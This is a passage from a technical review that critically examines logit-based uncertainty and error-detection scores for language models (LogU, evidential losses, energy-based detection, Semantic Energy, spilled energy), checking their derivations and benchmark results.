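The other argument is a proof that gradient descent increases the total evidence, which Ma and colleagues define as the sum of the top K logits. A step of size η raises the right token's logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηpᵢ. If the right token is among the top K, their sum changes by

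η(1 − P)

where P is the combined probability of the top K tokens. This is never negative, so the proof concludes that EU can only fall.

The algebra is correct for steps that act directly on the logits. But the gradient sums to zero, so the total increase in the top K logits equals the total decrease in the rest. The mean logit doesn't change, and the growth comes entirely from wider gaps between logits, which softmax preserves. The growth stops once the top K tokens have all the probability.

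In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate tokens, the logits of the three right answers average about 1 after three training examples, so EU with K = 3 is about 0.5. After 3,000 examples they average about 13, and EU is about 0.07. LogU therefore separates the rare question from the common one, as Ma and colleagues say it should. But the mean logit is zero in both cases, and entropy also separates them, at 6.9 for the rare question and 1.1 for the common one.

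The best reply is that real training updates shared weights rather than adjusting logits directly, so logit size could still correlate with familiarity through the side effects described earlier. Only experiments could establish whether this happens in a particular model.

Ma and colleagues say that LogU does not work for distilled models, which learn to reproduce a larger model's probabilities, because these models lose the strength of the evidence. But the gradient for matching probabilities qᵢ is pᵢ − qᵢ, which sums to zero just as it does in training on ordinary text. If LogU does fail on distilled models and work on others, the cause must be some other feature of their training.

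### Criticism of evidential deep learning

Critics of evidential deep learning doubt that training a language model to output evidence would yield a measure of ignorance. Bengs and colleagues argue that training on single labels cannot push a network to report its second-order uncertainty accurately.

A related problem appears in the training loss. Suppose the answers to a question occur in proportions qₖ, and the KL penalty applies to the whole Dirichlet with weight λ. The average loss is then lowest when

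αₖ = 1 + qₖ/λ

The proportions add up to 1, so the total evidence at this optimum is 1/λ, regardless of the number of training examples. With λ = 0.1 and three equally common answers, the total evidence is 10 and u is 3/13, or about 0.23, whether the network has seen 3 examples or 3,000. The total evidence was meant to count the examples, but the developer sets it by choosing λ. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* reaches this conclusion for a broad family of evidential losses.

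Defenders can reply that the optimum describes questions on which training has converged. For an input unlike the training data, the cross-entropy part has had little influence, and the penalty favours low evidence. The score may then rank unfamiliar inputs correctly even though its value is not a count of examples. The *Mirage* paper accepts that evidential classifiers often do well in practice, but disputes that this is because they measure epistemic uncertainty.

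*UT-ACA* (2026) trains evidential detectors to recognise uncertain tokens from the logits and hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using labels from a larger model. The better-documented detector was 70.9% accurate and found 74.5% of the uncertain tokens. An untrained score, the standard deviation of the ten largest logits, was 57.4% accurate and found 35.7%.

Training on labels therefore helped, but the comparison gives little support for evidence itself as a measure of uncertainty. The detector had labelled examples and hidden states, which the untrained score lacked. It also flagged tokens by the Dirichlet's average probability for the class "uncertain", not by the total evidence, and an ordinary classifier could provide that probability. The result doesn't count against LogU either, because adding a constant to all logits does not change their standard deviation.

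### Choosing a second emotion

Ma and colleagues propose lowering the sampling temperature during generation when EU is high, so that the model would vary its wording only where it has enough knowledge. The tweet experiment described earlier tests a simpler decision, whether to add a second emotion label.

The prompt lists 11 emotions, from anger to trust. With LLaMA-2 13B, LogU scored 86.2% and entropy scored 74.9%. Always giving one label scored 74.2%, and always giving two scored 73.7%. The rule based on top probability could also give a second label, but it scored 74.2%, no better than always giving one.

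Adding a second label when EU is low means adding one when the mean of the top K logits is high. As shown above, that mean includes the mean log-probability of the same tokens, which is highest when several candidates share the probability evenly. The mean log-probability is −0.69 for two logits of 19 and −1.13 for logits of 20 and 18. So part of LogU's signal makes a second label more likely exactly when a second emotion is plausible, and this part can still be computed after softmax.

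The experiment does not include a rule based on the mean log-probability of the top K tokens. Such a rule would show how much of LogU's advantage remains without the offset.

Choosing the threshold is another difficulty. Ma and colleagues sort the tweets by uncertainty, plot the score as more tweets receive a second label, and highlight the best point on each curve. Finding that point requires the correct labels, so a user would have to fix a threshold in advance and might not get the same advantage.

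### Predicting wrong answers on TruthfulQA

The second experiment asks how well LogU predicts wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because they tempt models into false answers. An answer counted as right if BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity between texts, gave it more than 0.5 against the reference answers. In a separate analysis, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct judged the answers against the references instead. The AUROC results were:

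| Model | LogU, BLEURT | Entropy, BLEURT | LogU, judge | Entropy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71.78% | 64.30% | 59.07% | 55.34% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 79.78% | 72.53% | 61.91% | 58.95% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 71.83% | 69.06% | 56.70% | 56.26% |
| LLaMA-3 3B | 71.03% | 68.64% | 66.16% | 64.76% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 73.63% | 66.50% | 61.10% | 58.33% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 69.67% | 63.96% | 61.04% | 55.26% |

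LogU beats entropy in all twelve comparisons. Its average lead is 5.5 percentage points when correctness is measured with BLEURT, but 2.8 when the model judges the answers. For LLaMA-2 70B with the model as judge, a variant of semantic entropy scores 56.72%, practically the same as LogU. Some of LogU's advantage therefore depends on using BLEURT, which rewards resemblance to a reference text.

The number of tokens in the average matters as well. For LLaMA-2 13B, with BLEURT labels:

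| Tokens averaged | LogU | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.70% | 56.62% |
| 5 | 66.95% | 55.90% |
| 10 | 73.84% | 62.31% |
| 25 | 79.78% | 72.53% |
| All | 69.08% | 68.76% |

The main results for this model use an average over 25 tokens, which was the best of the settings tried on the same benchmark. LogU's lead nearly disappears when the average covers the whole answer.

Using a fixed number of tokens also makes the score depend on answer length. The 25 least reliable tokens make up a quarter of a 100-token answer but include every token of a 20-token one, so longer answers tend to look less reliable even if their tokens are no worse. If longer answers also resemble the short references less, length alone would predict some of the BLEURT labels, but the baselines do not include length. But entropy used the same number of tokens, so length does not obviously explain LogU's lead over it.

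The sampling methods did poorly on TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers at a temperature of 0.5, reached only 49.2% for LLaMA-2 7B with BLEURT labels. TruthfulQA is hard for these methods because a model may repeat a popular misconception in every sample.

The experiment shows that LogU can be a better score than entropy, but it doesn't show why. Unlike entropy, LogU uses only the top K tokens, compares logits by ratio, and includes the offset. Running LogU on centred logits would remove only the offset, and the formulas would still work because the leading centred logits are normally positive.

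### Judging a closed model with a small one

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, which shares two authors with the LogU paper, scores a closed model's answers by computing LogU from a small proxy model. It collects ten answers from the closed model to each of about 100 prompts and trains the proxy, usually LLaMA-3 3B, to imitate them. It also trains a second network to distinguish the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and trains the proxy to make them harder to distinguish. To score a new answer, it runs the question and the closed model's answer through the proxy and computes LogU from the proxy's logits for each token.

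With GPT-4 as the closed model, LogU averaged an AUROC of 73.2% over three sets of questions, compared with 70.2% for the proxy's entropy and 66.8% for its probability. Across GPT-4, LLaMA-2 70B and Qwen3-32B, LogU scored higher than the proxy's entropy in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, both with Qwen3-32B, it scored two to three points lower.

The proxy's success casts doubt on the idea that LogU measures a model's accumulated evidence. On TruthfulQA, the proxy reached an AUROC of 78.0% on LLaMA-2 70B's answers before imitation training, which raised it only to 80.2%. LogU on LLaMA-2 70B's own logits reached 72.2%. So even before the small model was trained on the larger model's answers, it was better for detecting errors in them than LogU on the larger model's own logits. The small model's score may reflect how well known a fact is or how typical an answer's wording is, but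 it can't measure what the larger model learned in training.

The paper also compares LogU with entropy when both use the answering model's own logits. LogU does better in four of six comparisons, and one of its two losses comes from comparing the methods on different numbers of tokens. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, the main results for LLaMA-2 70B give LogU 58.98% and entropy 59.67%. The paper's analysis of token counts shows that LogU's figure is for a single token and entropy's is for all tokens. When both use the same number of tokens, LogU leads by 0.5 to 5.9 points.

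### Robots that ask for help

*INSIGHT* applies LogU to a robot arm in a toy kitchen. The controller, a model called π₀-FAST, turns camera images and a written instruction into tokens, which the system decodes into movements. For each token, *INSIGHT* computes the entropy, the negative log-probability, AU and EU. A small trained network uses the resulting sequences of scores to decide whether the robot should ask for help.

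On 160 attempts at familiar tasks, with labels for each step, the network was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a calibrated entropy threshold. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of needed alarms it raised, was 0.78, against 0.45 for the threshold. When the objects or their positions were new, the F1 scores were about equal, at 0.53 and 0.56.

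The network was trained on labelled examples and, unlike the threshold, could use changes in uncertainty over a sequence. The paper does not report results without AU and EU, so readers cannot tell whether the Dirichlet scores contributed anything beyond entropy and log-probability.

### When a false prompt lowers EU

A different group, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), used LogU's formulas in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* to study how text in the prompt affects uncertainty. They took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to contain plausible errors. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct one and with the false one.

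Correct passages fixed many wrong answers and lowered EU. EU also stayed low when false passages turned many right answers into wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues measured EU only at the most confident tokens of each answer, so it may have been higher at other tokens. Their motivating example follows the same pattern. When told that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election, Qwen2.5-7B named him as president, with higher logits than it had given its original answer.

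A sentence in the prompt can raise the logits of a false answer without adding to what the model learned in training. Low EU therefore does not necessarily mean that the model saw an answer often in training. The result also seems to conflict with the medical example, in which Ma and colleagues associate repeating a word from the context with high EU.

Zhou and colleagues predicted wrong answers better by using LogU to select tokens than by using AU or EU directly. They combined the hidden states of the most uncertain tokens and trained a classifier on the result.

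## Scoring answers with energy

LogU fails when the leading logits are negative, because evidence cannot be negative. Other methods treat a logit as a negated energy, which can have either sign. A token with a logit of 4 has an energy of −4, and the position as a whole has an energy of minus the log-partition. Low energy is supposed to indicate a reliable answer. Both kinds of energy change with the shared offset, so the usefulness of these scores also depends on whether the offset carries information.

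### A classifier's logits as energies

An energy-based model gives every possible input x a number E(x), its energy, and defines the input's probability as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible inputs. The formula comes from statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution. Z is usually impossible to compute, since nobody can add up a term for every possible image, but two inputs can still be compared by their energies.

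Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, applied this to image classifiers. They define the joint probability of an image x and a label y from the label's logit:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Summing p(x, y) over the labels gives p(x) = exp(L)/Z, where L is the log-partition of the image's logits. The energy of the image is −L. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probability of the label, so the classifier's predictions stay the same.

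Softmax leaves the shared offset of an image's logits undetermined, and this scheme uses that offset to represent how probable the image is. Cross-entropy does not train the offset, so Grathwohl and colleagues added a second loss term that raises the log-partition on real images and lowers it on images drawn from the model. To draw an image, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels towards lower energy, adding a little noise at each step.

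On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their model was 92.9% accurate, compared with 93.6% for a similar network without the extra term. It could also generate images. But as a detector of unfamiliar images its log-partition was weaker than its top softmax probability:

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, log-partition | AUROC, top probability |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 67% | 89% |
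| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 65% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 67% | 87% |
| CelebA (faces) | 75% | 79% |

So even in a model whose loss trained the log-partition to represent familiarity, the probabilities did better at this task.

### Unfamiliar images without extra training

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) left out the extra term and computed the log-partition from an ordinary classifier. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but log-partitions of 11.19 and 7.11.

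They tested the score on a CIFAR-10 classifier with six sets of unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the top probability also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar ones, while the log-partition accepted 33.0%. The average AUROC differed much less, at 90.9% for the top probability and 91.9% for the log-partition, and the log-partition had the lower AUROC on two sets. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%.

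Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of the training data. A small gradient step of size η on the logits changes the log-partition by about

η(p_y − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

where p_y is the right label's probability. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this is 0.16η if the first label is right and −0.44η if the third is. Training therefore does raise the log-partition of an image once the classifier mostly gets it right. As with the growth of LogU's top logits, however, all of the increase comes from wider gaps between the logits and none from their mean.

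The offset may therefore contribute nothing to the better detection. If the ten logits of each image average zero, the log-partition equals minus the mean log-probability of the ten classes. Anyone could then calculate 11.19 and 7.11 from the probabilities alone. The top probability barely shows the difference because it cannot exceed 1, whereas the log-probabilities of the other nine classes keep falling. Liu and colleagues did not compare the log-partition with the mean log-probability.

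"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also argues that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which would make it a better detector in principle. This follows if the density is defined as exp(L)/Z, but that density need not match the data. Adding a different constant to each image's logits can produce any density without changing the classifier's probabilities or its cross-entropy loss. The paper's other method avoids this problem by training the energy directly. It uses a large collection of unrelated images and penalises energies that are too high on familiar images or too low on unrelated ones. With this training, the share of unfamiliar images accepted at the same threshold fell to 3.3%, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

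Later work suggests that energy works on images partly because of the length of the hidden vector. *DAVIS* (2026) describes how trained image classifiers produce strong features for familiar inputs and weaker, more uniform features for unfamiliar ones, and uses the mean, maximum and standard deviation of those features as detection scores. A longer hidden vector scales up every logit. Doubling the toy model's hidden state gives logits of 8, 6 and 2 and raises the log-partition from 4.35 to 8.13.

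This explanation does not carry over to most language models, because their final normalisation gives the hidden state a nearly fixed length.

*CORE* (2026) points out that logits reflect only the part of the hidden vector that the output matrix uses, so no score computed from them, including energy, can detect an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits. This limitation does apply to language models, where a false answer with high logits would go undetected in the same way.

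*E-LANG* (Akbari, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang, 2022) uses energy to save computation in language models. A small T5 model answers an input if its log-partition is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the input to a much larger model. On the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, the pair was at least as accurate as the large model alone on every task and used, on average, 3.3 times less computation. For T5, *E-LANG* computes the energy from an extra classification layer trained for each task, so the result provides little evidence about the logits T5 uses to generate text.

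### Semantic Energy

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma and colleagues combine raw logits with the grouping of sampled answers used in semantic entropy. The method has four steps:

1. Sample n answers to the question and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Give each token an energy of minus its own logit.
3. Average the energies of an answer's tokens to get the energy of the answer.
4. Add up the energies of the answers in a group and divide by n.

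An answer's uncertainty is the energy of its group. The division in the last step is by the number of all samples, not the number in the group, so the size of the group affects the score. If a share s of the samples belongs to the group and their average logit is z̄, the group's energy is

E = −s·z̄

The formula multiplies agreement by logit size, so even an offset that is the same at every position can change the ranking of questions. Two invented questions show how:

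| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in the group | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average logit | 22 | 17 |
| Energy | −17.6 | −17.0 |
| Energy after adding 10 to every logit | −25.6 | −27.0 |

The addition makes the answer to B look more reliable than the answer to A, reversing their original order without changing any probability. The larger the offset, the more the score depends on agreement alone.

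Negative logits reverse the effect of agreement. Suppose z-loss has brought the log-partition to zero, so that the logits are log-probabilities, and the chosen tokens' logits average −0.5 for every answer. A group with all five samples has an energy of 0.5 and a group with one sample has 0.1, so an answer that appeared only once looks more reliable than one that appeared every time. A user should check that the chosen tokens' logits are positive before applying the method to a new model.

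Ma and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B, with TriviaQA and a Chinese set of short factual questions. The AUROC results for all questions were:

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% |

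Semantic Energy did better in all four comparisons, by 2.8 to 5.9 points. The advantage remained when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering and the score used only the final answer. Using the group's energy also worked better than using a single answer's energy. This is expected whether or not logits measure knowledge, because the group's energy depends partly on how often the model gave the answer.

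### When all the samples agree

The method's main purpose is to separate right from wrong answers when every sample has the same meaning. Semantic entropy is then zero for every question, so all pairs are ties and its AUROC is 50% by construction. Semantic Energy still varies:

| Model and questions | Right answers in this group | AUROC, Semantic Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 55.8% | 66.7% |
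| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 85.9% | 65.8% |

The average gain of more than 13 points is therefore measured against a score that cannot distinguish any of these answers. Even with that gain, most errors go undetected, because a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers would still accept between 80% and 88% of the wrong ones.

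When all samples agree, s is 1. Each logit is the token's log-probability plus the log-partition, so the energy is the negated sum of the mean log-probability and the mean log-partition over the tokens. The mean log-probability can be computed without raw logits. It also varies between questions in this group, so it could account for some or all of the 13 points. *Semantic Energy* compares energy only with semantic entropy, so the experiment cannot show whether the log-partition adds anything.

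The theory behind the score makes this gap more serious. Ma and colleagues distinguish the sum that softmax computes over the model's vocabulary from an ideal sum over every continuation possible in the real world. They treat the ideal sum as the correct denominator and assume, for simplicity, that it is the same at every position. A raw logit is then the logarithm of an ideal probability plus a constant. If the softmax sum were also constant, the energy of an agreed answer would rank questions exactly as the mean log-probability does.

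The method therefore works only if the vocabulary's log-partition varies with how much of the real world the model has covered. Cross-entropy training does not ensure this. The assumption about the ideal sum also depends on an arbitrary choice among equivalent output matrices. Adding a vector a to every row gives an equivalent matrix but multiplies the ideal sum by exp(a·h), which differs between positions, so a sum that is constant for one matrix is generally not constant for the other.

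Ma and colleagues concede much of this at the end of the paper. They write that logits are "not strictly equivalent to energy" and behave like energy only because of the starting weights and regularisation. They attribute the problem to cross-entropy ignoring the scale of the logits, though it ignores only their offset. Their concession is still more accurate than the LogU paper's claim that cross-entropy constrains the logits themselves, and it implies that the score's success depends on how each model was trained.

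### Spilled energy

Semantic Energy requires several samples. The method in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, ICLR 2026) needs only one answer, but it compares logits from two neighbouring steps.

Take a token with logit z at the step that produced it. Once the token is part of the text, the model computes a new set of logits for the next position, with a log-partition L′. The energy of the token is −z, and the energy of the next position, which Minut and colleagues call the marginal energy, is −L′. Spilled energy is the difference between them:

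ΔE = L′ − z

The token's own step has a log-partition L, and z = log p + L. Substituting this gives

ΔE = −log p + (L′ − L)

Spilled energy is the token's negative log-probability plus the change in the log-partition from one step to the next. The first term, often called surprisal, is the training loss on that token. Only the second term requires raw logits.

Suppose the toy model has chosen "Canberra" and the next hidden state is (1, 2). The logit of "Canberra" is 4 and the next log-partition is 5.17, so the spilled energy is 1.17, of which 0.35 is surprisal and 0.82 is the change in log-partition. Adding 10 to all the logits at both steps doesn't change the spilled energy, because the additions cancel. But the shifted output matrix from the earlier example adds 10 to every logit at the first step and 5 at the next. The logit of "Canberra" is then 14, the next log-partition is 10.17, and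 the spilled energy is −3.83, although every probability is the same.

When spilled energy is summed over an answer, every log-partition except the first and last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the first and last differ by 5, they change the average over 20 tokens by 0.25. The average spilled energy of a long answer is therefore close to its average surprisal, and raw logits can make a large difference only for short answers or individual tokens.

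### Why the two energies need not be equal

Minut and colleagues maintain that the spilled energy should be zero in a model that handles language correctly, so that a large value reveals an inconsistency. Their argument starts from the chain rule for three tokens:

p(x₀, x₁, x₂) = p(x₂ | x₀, x₁) · p(x₁ | x₀) · p(x₀)

Each conditional probability is a ratio of two joint probabilities. The probability p(x₀, x₁) is the denominator of the first factor and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. Softmax also computes a ratio, with the exponential of the chosen logit as the numerator and the sum of all the exponentials as the denominator. The method equates the numerators of the two ratios, and likewise the denominators. The sum at one step and the chosen exponential at the step before would then both represent p(x₀, x₁), and should be equal.

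But a ratio does not determine its numerator and denominator, since 3/4 and 300/400 are equal. Adding a constant to all logits at one step scales both parts of the softmax ratio equally, so the conditional probability stays the same. The chain rule concerns only conditional probabilities, so it still holds exactly. A model that predicted language perfectly could therefore have any amount of spilled energy.

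An appendix to the paper proves that the normalising constant for the text with the new token equals the one for the text without it. Both constants belong to the same step, so the proof does not connect the offsets of neighbouring steps. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that neither the architecture nor the loss makes the energies match.

Zero spilled energy at every token would require L′ = L + log p, so the log-partition would have to fall by each token's surprisal. With an average surprisal of 2, it would be 2,000 lower after 1,000 tokens. Most language models could not do this, because their fixed-length hidden state and fixed output matrix keep the logits within a limited range. Over a long text, their average spilled energy must therefore stay close to the average surprisal, and can approach zero only if the text becomes almost perfectly predictable.

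If a model trained with z-loss has a log-partition of zero at every position, its spilled energy equals the surprisal. In the paper's analysis of temperature, dividing the logits by a very large temperature brings them all close to zero, and the size of the spilled energy approaches log V for a vocabulary of V tokens, which is the surprisal of a token chosen uniformly at random.

Spilled energy could still detect errors, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to do so better than surprisal.

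### A sign that changes within the definition

Anyone implementing spilled energy has to settle its sign first, because the paper gives both. It defines spilled energy as −Eᵐ + Eˡ, where Eᵐ is the marginal energy −L′ and Eˡ is the token's energy −z. That gives L′ − z, the form used above, but the paper expands it as z − L′ in the same equation. One of Minut and colleagues' conference slides defines both energies without minus signs, and another gives the marginal energy a minus sign.

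The paper's results and analysis imply different signs for the score. In the arithmetic experiment, wrong answers have higher values, as expected from L′ − z, which includes surprisal with a plus sign. The paper also reports inflated values for punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible and surprisal tends to be high. The temperature analysis, however, uses z − L′.

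Reversing the sign of a one-token score turns an AUROC of 73% into 27%, which is easy to notice with labelled examples. For longer answers, the best results come from taking the minimum over the answer's tokens, so the sign also affects which token determines the score. If two tokens score 1 and 6 under L′ − z, the minimum comes from the less suspicious token. Under z − L′ they score −1 and −6, and the minimum comes from the more suspicious one. Both versions are worth trying on labelled answers.

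### Arithmetic and nine benchmarks

In the arithmetic experiment, Minut and colleagues compared correct sums of 13-digit numbers with sums they had altered by a random amount. This amount was between 1,000 and 10,000 in the easiest version and between 1 and 10 in the hardest. In LLaMA-3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B, spilled energy separated the correct sums from the altered ones better than the raw logit or the marginal energy did, especially when the changes were small.

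The researchers, not the model, produced the wrong digits in this test. A model that can do the sum should give an altered digit a low probability, so surprisal alone may separate the two sets, but the paper does not plot surprisal.

The other experiments use the models' own errors on nine benchmarks, which range from factual questions to film reviews and mathematics. The baselines are the raw logit, the model's own judgement of whether its answer is true, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on internal activations. The average AUROC was:

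| Model | Spilled energy | Marginal energy, better version | Raw logit | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 68.69% | 59.36% | 56.89% | 62.84% |
| LLaMA-3-Instruct | 73.16% | 65.72% | 54.62% | 64.16% |
| Mistral | 73.94% | 77.19% | 49.51% | 62.11% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 77.49% | 71.12% | 63.44% | 65.56% |

Spilled energy, which needs no training, was best in three of the four models. The probes' averages mostly come from probes trained on one benchmark and tested on another. When trained and tested on the same benchmark, the probes for LLaMA-3-Instruct scored between 76% and 96%. Spilled energy is therefore more attractive when a user has no labelled answers to similar questions.

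Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. For LLaMA-3-Instruct, spilled energy reached 87% on TriviaQA and 89% on questions about films, but only 48% on the sentiment of film reviews and 55% on Winogrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to.

The comparison with the raw logit is less favourable to spilled energy than the main table suggests. That table uses the minimum over the answer's tokens for spilled energy but the maximum for the logit's energy. An appendix also gives the minimum for the logit's energy, though only for the base LLaMA-3 model, and it averages 72.57%, compared with 68.69% for spilled energy. Changing how the tokens are combined shifted the raw logit's result by more than 15 points, which is larger than the gap between the two methods in the main table.

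Minut and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may make the raw logit overconfident, since its average falls from 56.89% to 54.62% in LLaMA-3. In Mistral it rises from 49.51% to 63.44%, so the explanation does not hold for both models.

Neither the main results nor the appendix includes the token's log-probability as a baseline. The logits already determine it, so including it would need no further computation, and comparing it with spilled energy would isolate the contribution of L′ − L. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the nine benchmarks whether spilled energy detects errors because of raw logits or because it contains the surprisal.

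### Finding the answer inside the answer

Using spilled energy also requires knowing which tokens contain the answer. In "The capital of Italy is Rome", only "Rome" should count. For tasks with a fixed list of labels, the researchers searched the text for a label. For open questions, they prompted another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to copy out the short answer, and tried up to five times if the result did not occur in the text. This succeeded for 87% to 94% of the answers, depending on the task, and they excluded the rest.

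Restricting the score to these tokens improved the average AUROC of spilled energy by 24%, compared with 9% for the raw logit. Spilled energy's AUROC on complete answers was therefore about 49%, no better than guessing, if the 24% is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is a relative gain. Either way, much of the method's success comes from locating the answer, which requires running a second model for open questions. A fair comparison would compute surprisal on the same tokens.

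### Marginal energy changes direction

Marginal energy uses the log-partition alone, with no surprisal from the chosen token, so it is a more direct test of what raw logits add. Its direction changes between models and benchmarks. These are the AUROC results when the score is the maximum over the answer's tokens:

| Benchmark | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-3-Instruct | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
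| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 10.9% | 89.9% | 96.0% | 17.6% |
| Mathematics | 68.8% | 27.1% | 62.3% | 26.5% |
| HotpotQA with supporting text | 76.9% | 30.7% | 86.8% | 33.4% |
| TriviaQA | 67.5% | 80.1% | 92.3% | 65.5% |

An AUROC of 11% is as informative as one of 89%, but only if the user knows to reverse the score. On MNLI, instruction tuning reversed the score's direction in both model families, but in opposite ways. A user who chose a direction on TriviaQA and applied it to mathematics with LLaMA-3-Instruct would mostly flag correct answers as errors.

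On film reviews, the maximum and the minimum give AUROCs that add up to exactly 100% for every model, such as 85.63% and 14.37% for LLaMA-3-Instruct. If the label is a single token, its maximum and minimum are the same number and should have the same AUROC. The totals suggest that the evaluation treats a high value as a sign of a wrong answer for one and a right answer for the other. Choosing between the two versions after seeing the results therefore also means choosing the direction of the score.

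Some of the values are also implausibly high for a measure of knowledge. On MNLI, spilled energy reaches 99.97% for the base LLaMA-3 model, and marginal energy reaches 100% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. MNLI has only three labels. If a model is usually right when it gives one label and wrong when it gives another, a score that only reflects which label it gave would separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Comparing scores only among answers that give the same label would test this.

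### Ranking scientific hypotheses

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, August 2026) makes the comparison that the other two lack. It uses 1,323 scientific papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model receives the background and research question, followed by one of 16 hypotheses. One comes from the paper, and the other 15 are plausible but incorrect. The researchers score each hypothesis separately, by its tokens' average negative log-probability or by their average negated logit, and record how often the paper's hypothesis ranks first. Random choice would succeed 6% of the time.

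The two scores use the same text, the same tokens and the same averaging, and differ only in the average log-partition.

| Model | Log-probability | Raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All models | 33.1% | 32.8% |

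Raw logits helped three models, one of them by 21 points, but made no difference on average. Rajwal and colleagues describe the two scores as roughly comparable for GPT OSS, Phi-4 and Gemma 4. But the raw logit was about 8 points worse for Phi-4 and Gemma 4, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for either model.

In the small Llama models, the log-partition clearly contains information that the tokens' average log-probability leaves out. This is the best evidence so far in favour of raw logits. It is not yet evidence for the offset, because the log-partition also depends on the gaps between logits, which softmax preserves. Rajwal and colleagues also caution that 53.1% is the best of 14 combinations, which they picked after seeing the results.

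They suspect that Gemma 2 does badly because it soft-caps its logits, which compresses the differences in size that the raw score relies on. But if the cap had removed the variation in the log-partition, the two scores would rank the hypotheses alike, and the raw logit would also succeed about 35% of the time. It succeeds only 13.5% of the time, so the log-partition does vary in Gemma 2 and tends to favour incorrect hypotheses. The contrast with Gemma 4, which they say lacks the same cap, is also doubtful, because Kadav and colleagues list Gemma 4 among the soft-capped models.

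The models' rankings also agree much less by raw logit than by log-probability. All seven models put the real hypothesis first for 167 papers when ranked by log-probability, but for only 3 when ranked by raw logit. Gemma 2 puts it first by raw logit for only about 180 papers, so the count for all seven can't be higher than that, but 3 is still far lower. If the log-partition mainly reflected how well supported a hypothesis is, models trained on much of the same literature should agree more often. The low agreement fits better with an offset that depends on each model's training.

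Memorisation is unlikely to explain the Llama results, because the papers appeared in 2024 or later and the Llama models' training data end in December 2023. Writing style is harder to rule out, because experts wrote the real hypotheses. These may read better than the alternatives, and both scores could reflect that difference.

Rajwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5, a commercial model from 2025, to read all 16 hypotheses and name the five most plausible. It put the real hypothesis first for 16.6% of the papers, about half as often as the open models did on average when the hypotheses were ranked by log-probability. Ranking by log-probability, which doesn't require raw logits, therefore gave most of the advantage over a prompted judge.

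## Using scores that the shared offset cannot change

Subtracting one logit from another cancels the shared offset, and so does subtracting the mean logit or the log-partition. Scores built from such differences still depend on how far apart the logits are. They have the same value for every equivalent output matrix, and a user can compute them from log-probabilities. The table compares some of these scores with LogU's reliability, and every average in it uses both logits.

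| Score | Logits 20, 18 | Logits 30, 28 | Logits 40, 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| DeepConf's token confidence | 1.13 | 1.13 | 2.02 |
| First-token confidence | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| LogU's reliability | 29.5 | 43.9 | 56.9 |

With only two tokens, the first five scores all depend on the margin alone, so they rank predictions identically. With more tokens they can disagree. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, the leading candidates have a logit of 15 and all other tokens have 0:

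| Prediction | Margin | Standard deviation | Self-certainty | Token confidence (top 20) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 15 | 0.47 | 8.08 | 14.25 | 0.00 |
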